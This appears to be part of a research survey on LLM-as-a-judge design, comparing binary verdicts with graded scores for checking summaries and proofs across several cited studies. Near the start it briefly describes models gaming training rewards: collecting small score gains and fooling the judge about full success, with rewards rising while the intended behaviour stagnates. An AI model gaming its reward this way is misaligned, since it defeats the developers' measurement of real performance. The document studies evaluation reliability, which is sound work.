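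The experiment is good evidence for the all-or-nothing reward as a whole, but weaker evidence against a middle grade. The two rewards differed in how they checked answers as well as in how they scored them. VeriScore assessed claims one by one, while the all-or-nothing checker read the whole answer at once, with more retrieved text, and looked only for contradictions. An answer could still earn the all-or-nothing reward if it included a claim that the web pages neither supported nor contradicted, although Luo and colleagues' definition would make that claim inconsistent. The comparison also did not include training with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, which leave much less room for collecting small gains than a continuous score does.

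Finer scores have also helped in training. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to choose the best of several answers and trained models to prefer it. Replacing a 5-point scale with a probability-weighted score on a 100-point scale raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 20.9% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.1% to 18.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The scores were used only to rank answers to the same question, so a model could not benefit from raising its score slightly during training.

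Developers can record grades and still resist this kind of gaming. A training system can save "partial" in its log, where it would expose a stretch, and give a reward only for full success. A model can also game pass/fail rewards by learning to fool the judge about full success. Cole cites several studies in which these rewards rose while the intended behaviour stagnated or got worse.

### Noise in the grades

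If a judge cannot reliably tell "partial" from "full", a third grade may record little more than chance. Yes/no verdicts have the same problem. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that three models' yes/no labels on SummaC had a Krippendorff's alpha between runs of 0.33 to 0.79. When the same models compared two chatbot conversations and could choose either one or a tie, alpha was 0.27 to 0.56. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same answer on all three runs in only 61% of cases. The tasks are too different to show that the third option caused the lower agreement.

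Merging a judge's grades into two labels can make scores noisier. Suppose a judge, run repeatedly on one summary, answers "yes" half the time and "mostly" the other half. Under strict parsing, which counts "mostly" as a no, the summary's score varies between 1 and 0. If "mostly" earns half credit, the score varies between 1 and 0.5. But if the judge alternates between "mostly" and "no", strict parsing gives a steady 0 and half credit adds noise. The evaluator can check which pattern is more common by running the judge several times on a sample of summaries.

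Repeated runs also improve accuracy. On SummaC, taking the majority of three yes/no verdicts raised the three models' balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Turning off random sampling, so that each model always gave the same answer, slightly lowered accuracy for all three. Making a judge repeatable therefore doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Items on which the runs disagree are natural candidates for human review, even if the judge never hedges.

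Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested the effect of the scale more directly. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues used it to separate the quality of a text from the wording of the judge's prompt. They gave seven models the original prompt and three versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, then estimated one underlying quality for each text:

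reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + estimation error).

A value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation reflects differences between texts, and Choi and colleagues treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value. The table shows the range across the seven models for replies in a set of conversations.

| Criteria | Scale | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 2 points | 0.34–0.53 |
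| Groundedness | 2 points | 0.70–0.73 |
| Naturalness, coherence, engagingness | 3 points | 0.57–0.87 |
| The same three criteria | 5 points | 0.90–0.95 |
| The same three criteria | 7 points | 0.81–0.97 |

The two yes/no criteria differ greatly, so the number of grades is not the only influence. The last three rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same texts and criteria. Moving from three points to five helped, but moving to seven brought no consistent gain. The extra grades were therefore not mostly noise, at least up to five. However, a judge can score well on this measure by separating texts finely and repeatably even if it separates them incorrectly, for example by always preferring longer replies.

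Wang, Song and colleagues tested consistency differently. They asked each judge to score two answers separately and also to compare them directly, and counted a conflict when the results did not match. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and a 5-point scale, 23.3% of pairs conflicted. Their method has the judge score on a finer scale, then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge gives a 60% chance to a 4 and a 40% chance to a 5, the result is 4.4. If the 40% goes to a 3 instead, the result is 3.6. An ordinary 5-point score would be 4 in both cases. The full method reduced conflicts to 14.9%.

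Part of that reduction follows from the definition. Wang and colleagues count a conflict whenever two answers have equal scores but the judge prefers one of them. Finer scores produce fewer ties, and even breaking ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts. For this judge, the new scores were closer than the old ones to human-checked scores in only 52% to 55% of cases. The evidence that coarse scales discard real distinctions is therefore sound, but the 8-point drop overstates how much better the finer scores are.

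Fine grades look less reliable when they are compared with people's judgments. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash assess 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On a yes/no question about factual accuracy, it matched the reference label 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, it chose the exact reference grade only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one grade 85% to 93% of the time. One-grade errors have little effect on an average over many conversations if they go in both directions, but they make a filter misclassify a conversation when the cut-off lies between the two grades.

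Other comparisons favour grades, but the result depends on the measure of agreement. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) compared GPT-4o with ten experts in judging revised entry criteria for clinical trials. Kappa was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4 and 0.29 for a yes/no judgement of whether a revision was acceptable. Only the first figure uses quadratic weights, so the gap is weak evidence of which format is more reliable. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied one set of measures to three numerical scales and found that people and models agreed best on the scale from 0 to 5, although the pattern varied between tasks. Together with Choi and colleagues' result, this suggests that five or six grades suit ratings of general quality. A judge of factual consistency may need fewer, because each additional grade needs a definition that separates it from the grades next to it.

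## Asking for two labels or merging grades afterwards

An evaluator who needs a yes or a no can offer the judge only those two answers, or can ask for a grade and convert it by a stated rule, as in DRBench Pro. With a forced choice, the judge sets the cutoff for borderline summaries, and the evaluator cannot see where it is.

### One borderline summary by both routes

Suppose the article gives the cost of the library repairs as £2.96 million, and the summary gives it as £3 million but is otherwise right. Suppose also, as in Cole's argument, that the judge has a latent score from 0 to 100 for how well the article supports a summary, and that this summary scores 78. When the prompt allows only yes or no, the judge accepts anything above 70, so it answers yes. When the prompt offers three grades, the judge answers "fully consistent" above 85 and "not consistent" below 40, so it answers "partly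 consistent" for this summary. The table adds three other summaries.

| Latent score | Asked for yes or no | Asked for a grade | Grade under strict parsing | Grade under lenient parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | Yes | Fully | Yes | Yes |
| 78 (rounded cost) | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| 55 | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| 20 | No | Not | No | No |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a judge's direct answers need not match either way of merging its grades. With the forced choice, the evaluator sees the same yes for the rounded cost as for the summary that scored 95. If a new version of the judge moved its cut-off from 70 to 80, the answer for the rounded cost would become no, and the output would not show why. With grades, the evaluator can see that the rounded cost was a middling case and count the others like it.

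Even with graded labels, the judge still decides where "fully" ends and "partly" begins, and under strict parsing every label depends on that boundary. An evaluator who merges grades therefore has to define the grades as carefully as the rule for merging them.

### Sixty judges with two answers

Vaugrante and Hagendorff built 60 judges by combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge marked the same 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam as correct or incorrect. The judges saw the right answer beside each response, so the task was easier than checking a summary against an article. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

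The judges differed far more in the direction of their errors. The share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Multiplying these shares by the number of errors gives the number of wrong answers accepted. Each row of the table covers 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Lenient share of errors |
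|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short, with 4 examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long, with 14 examples | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The long prompt removed 81 lenient errors and added 150 strict ones compared with the minimal prompt. Accuracy barely moved, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change. Under the long prompt, the judge must mark a multi-part answer false if any part is wrong or missing. The judge must also check the reasoning behind a matching answer, so the cut-off for multi-part answers may not be the only cause of the shift.

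The same prompt affected the models very differently. GPT-5.5 went from 31 lenient and 7 strict errors to 18 of each, and its accuracy barely changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 4 strict errors to 54, while its lenient errors rose from 19 to 22. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 2 strict errors with either prompt, but its lenient errors fell from 74 with the minimal prompt to 61 with the long one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that this model may have favoured the answers because a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote them. Stating a cut-off in the prompt evidently does not make all judges apply the same one.

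The gold labels make some of these figures hard to interpret. When at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed on an item, their verdict became its gold label, and the researchers labeled only the remaining 47 items by hand. If 54 judges made the same mistake, it would therefore have counted as correct. Mean accuracy on the 47 hand-labeled items was 64.4%.

This especially affects the strict errors. About 125 of the 150 strict errors that the long prompt added were on items where the gold label was just the majority verdict. On those items, a judge that followed the long prompt and found a flaw the others had missed would have been marked wrong. The long prompt clearly made judges say "no" more often, but it is much less clear that it made them too strict.

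Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts because detail did not make the judges more accurate. That advice suits an evaluator who considers the two kinds of error equally bad. It suits a filter less well, because an evaluator who makes the judge choose between two labels controls its strictness mainly through the prompt.

### Lenient judges of proofs

Grades themselves might make judges lenient. A judge could give a flawed answer 0.9 for its good parts, and a rule that counts 0.9 or higher as a yes would then pass it. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) tested this on university-level mathematics in *QEDBENCH*. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 people with doctoral-level training graded them at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. Seven judges used the same grades, and a proof passed if it received at least 0.9.

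A proof gets 0.9 if it leaves a small point unexplained and 0.75 if it contains a small, isolated error, so a proof with a minor omission passes this cut-off but one with an error does not. An evaluator of summaries could separate omissions and loose phrasing from unsupported claims in the same way.

The human experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues call their strongest judge, still passed 38.0% of the failed proofs.

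Gonzalez and colleagues then asked the judges for a strict pass or fail, and the lenient ones still accepted many proofs that people had rejected. Partial credit therefore cannot fully explain these judges' leniency. It may still explain part of it, because the researchers do not give the pass rates that would show whether leniency rose or fell.

Another possible cause is that the judges often gave a proof a passing or overly generous score even when their written critiques identified a serious flaw. Neither a forced choice nor a merging rule can fix this, because both use the judge's final decision. A parser that marks a proof as failing whenever the critique identifies an error might do better, if the critiques are accurate.

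Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation. The correlation between its grades and the experts' was 0.69 with the original rubric and 0.67 with the stricter one. The researchers conclude that the model's own standards largely override such instructions. Because the experts had used the original rubric, the comparison shows that the judge changed little, but not whether the change was an improvement.

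This result is compatible with Vaugrante and Hagendorff's finding that longer prompts make judges stricter. Their long prompt reversed only about 3% of verdicts, but this had a large effect on the balance of errors because there were few errors to begin with.

### The scale before the merge

An evaluator who asks for grades must also choose a scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* compared three scales by having 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher than the other. The table compares the average human score with the average model score.

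| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |

The scale from 0 to 5 did best overall and on summaries, but not on every task. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Because raters could give fractions on all three scales, the study compared ranges rather than numbers of grades. It had no yes/no condition, so it offers no evidence on whether grading works better than a forced choice.

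A judge may not give equivalent scores on different scales, which matters more for merging. When each model scored the SummEval summaries on all three scales, the coefficient across scales was 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.60 for the much smaller Mistral-7B. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar effect in toxicity ratings of sentences, where changing only the scale shifted a judge's average bias by up to 0.93 points on a 7-point scale. Most of the effect came from a scale from −3 to 3, probably because its zero suggests "neutral" and not merely the midpoint. A rule such as "pass at 80% of the maximum" can therefore be lenient on one scale and strict on another.

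### Conservative, neutral and permissive instructions

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. Two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, judged answers to medical and scientific questions one criterion at a time, giving a true/false verdict in one version and a rating from 0 to 10 in another. Two other models wrote the answers, so there were eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model.

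The researchers ran each version under three instructions to see how easily the verdicts changed. The conservative instruction told the judge to give credit only for what was directly observable in the answer and to treat indirect or ambiguous support as a failure. The permissive one also allowed credit for anything that the answer as a whole reasonably supported. The neutral one left the prompt unchanged. All three concern how much evidence is enough, so they are more relevant to hedges that express doubt than to hedges that express degree.

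Ratings were more robust to these instructions than true/false verdicts in seven of the eight combinations. The two measures are defined differently, however. A true/false verdict counts as robust only if it is the same under all three instructions, whereas a rating loses robustness in proportion to how far it moves:

robustness of a rating = 1 − (highest rating − lowest rating) / 10.

A rating that falls from 6 to 4 therefore scores 0.8, although a cut-off at 5 could change the verdict from yes to no.

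The measures are related. A rating that moves from 6 to 4 crosses two of the ten possible cut-offs between 0 and 10, so the formula gives the robustness of the merged labels averaged over all ten. But an evaluator uses only one cut-off, and if many ratings lie near it, the merged labels could be less stable than a forced yes or no. To find out whether they are, Zhang and colleagues would need to merge the ratings at one chosen cut-off and count how many labels change.

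The same caution applies to the other comparisons. Ratings were more repeatable over five identical runs in seven of the eight combinations, again measured by distance. They were more accurate than true/false verdicts in three of four cases with Qwen as the judge, and less accurate in all four with GPT-OSS-20B. Three stronger models supplied the gold labels, by majority vote for true/false verdicts and by averaging for ratings, so each format had its own gold standard.

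The experiments also show how easily a judge's hidden cut-off can move. Asking for the true/false verdict before the explanation made the verdicts more favourable overall. Asking Qwen to assess all the criteria in one call had the same effect, which was stronger for criteria early or midway through the list than for those near the end. GPT-OSS-20B was much less sensitive to this. An evaluator might make either change to save time or money without realising it also changes how strict the judge is.

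### Choosing a route

For a single run, the two routes take about the same amount of compute, since each needs one reply per item. Grades take more preparation, because someone has to define the boundaries and teach them to the human raters. That work is worthwhile if the evaluator later wants a different cut-off, because stored grades can be merged again without new runs. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had to collect 12,000 new verdicts for each prompt.

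Grades are also easier to audit, because readers can see from the counts at each grade how many items depended on the merging rule. With a forced choice, as with a two-value schema, they can inspect the prompt but not the cut-off the judge applied. Gold labels let them measure only the cut-off's overall effect, through the recall for each label.

It is unclear whether asking for two labels or merging grades afterwards gives more stable verdicts. Ratings were more stable on average in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but strict merging accepts only the top grade, which most models gave to SummEval summaries far less often than people did. Strict merging of those ratings would reject most of the good summaries, whereas ChatGPT accepted nearly all of them when asked for a yes or a no.

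The better choice depends on how people made the gold labels. If people chose between two labels, as Nahum and colleagues' crowd workers did, the judge should get the same two options and the same instructions. If the gold labels came from merged ratings, the judge can use the same rating scale, but the evaluator should set the judge's cut-off on labelled data because a judge's 4 may not mean the same as a person's.

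If the gold labels allow either approach, grades with written definitions seem the better default, because the evaluator can see which items were borderline. The evaluator should still report that the grades were merged, since the judge might have answered a yes/no question differently.

### An experiment to separate them

None of these studies isolates the effect of asking for two labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's accuracy experiment used only yes/no verdicts. Gonzalez and colleagues tried both formats with their judges but took their human labels from grades, and Zhang and colleagues used other models for their gold labels. A better experiment would give the same judges the same summaries with both prompts, keeping the definition of consistency, field order and model settings fixed.

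The experiment should run each prompt several times on each judge, because some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the prompt's wording, and those changes could be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. On Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 47 hardest items, two judges that differed only in reasoning effort disagreed 13.5% of the time, although effort had no overall effect on leniency.

People should also label the summaries both ways. Some raters, chosen at random, would answer yes or no and the others would choose a grade, so that nobody's first answer could influence a second. Each summary needs several raters in each group, because one rater may not represent the rest. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an early version of their work on response sets, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated decisions about which outputs to filter. Decisions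 based on one person's rating differed from those based on the whole population of raters on 30% of items. A third group could mark every answer they found reasonable, which would separate ambiguous items from partly supported ones.

The analysis would compare the judges' direct and merged labels with the direct and merged human labels. If each kind of judge label agrees best with the same kind of human label, the result only supports collecting judge labels the same way as the gold labels. If the judges' direct labels agree better with both kinds of human label, asking for two labels has a real advantage.

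The experiment could also show where such an advantage comes from. Take the judge invented earlier, which hedges on 5% of consistent summaries and 20% of inconsistent ones and has a balanced accuracy of 72.5% under strict parsing. Let a be the share of its hedged consistent summaries that get a yes when the prompt removes the middle grade, and b the same share for its hedged inconsistent summaries. If its other verdicts stay the same, then in percentage points

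balanced accuracy with a forced choice = 72.5 + 2.5a − 10b.

If the judge guesses, so that a and b are both 0.5, the result is 68.75%, the same as with half credit. If it can tell the two groups apart, with a at 0.9 and b at 0.1, the result is 73.75%, which is better than strict parsing. A forced choice beats strict merging when a times the hedge rate on consistent items exceeds b times the hedge rate on inconsistent items. For this judge, that means a must be more than four times b.

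Estimating *a* would take many summaries, because at a hedge rate of 5% the judge hedges on only about 100 of every 2,000 consistent summaries. The researchers would need fewer human labels if they first ran the graded prompt on a large pool, then sent people all the hedged summaries and a random sample of the rest, and weighted the results back to the original proportions. They would need fresh runs for the comparison, because some of the hedges would not recur. Those runs would also test the assumption behind the formula by showing how often a plain yes or no changes when the prompt drops the middle grade.
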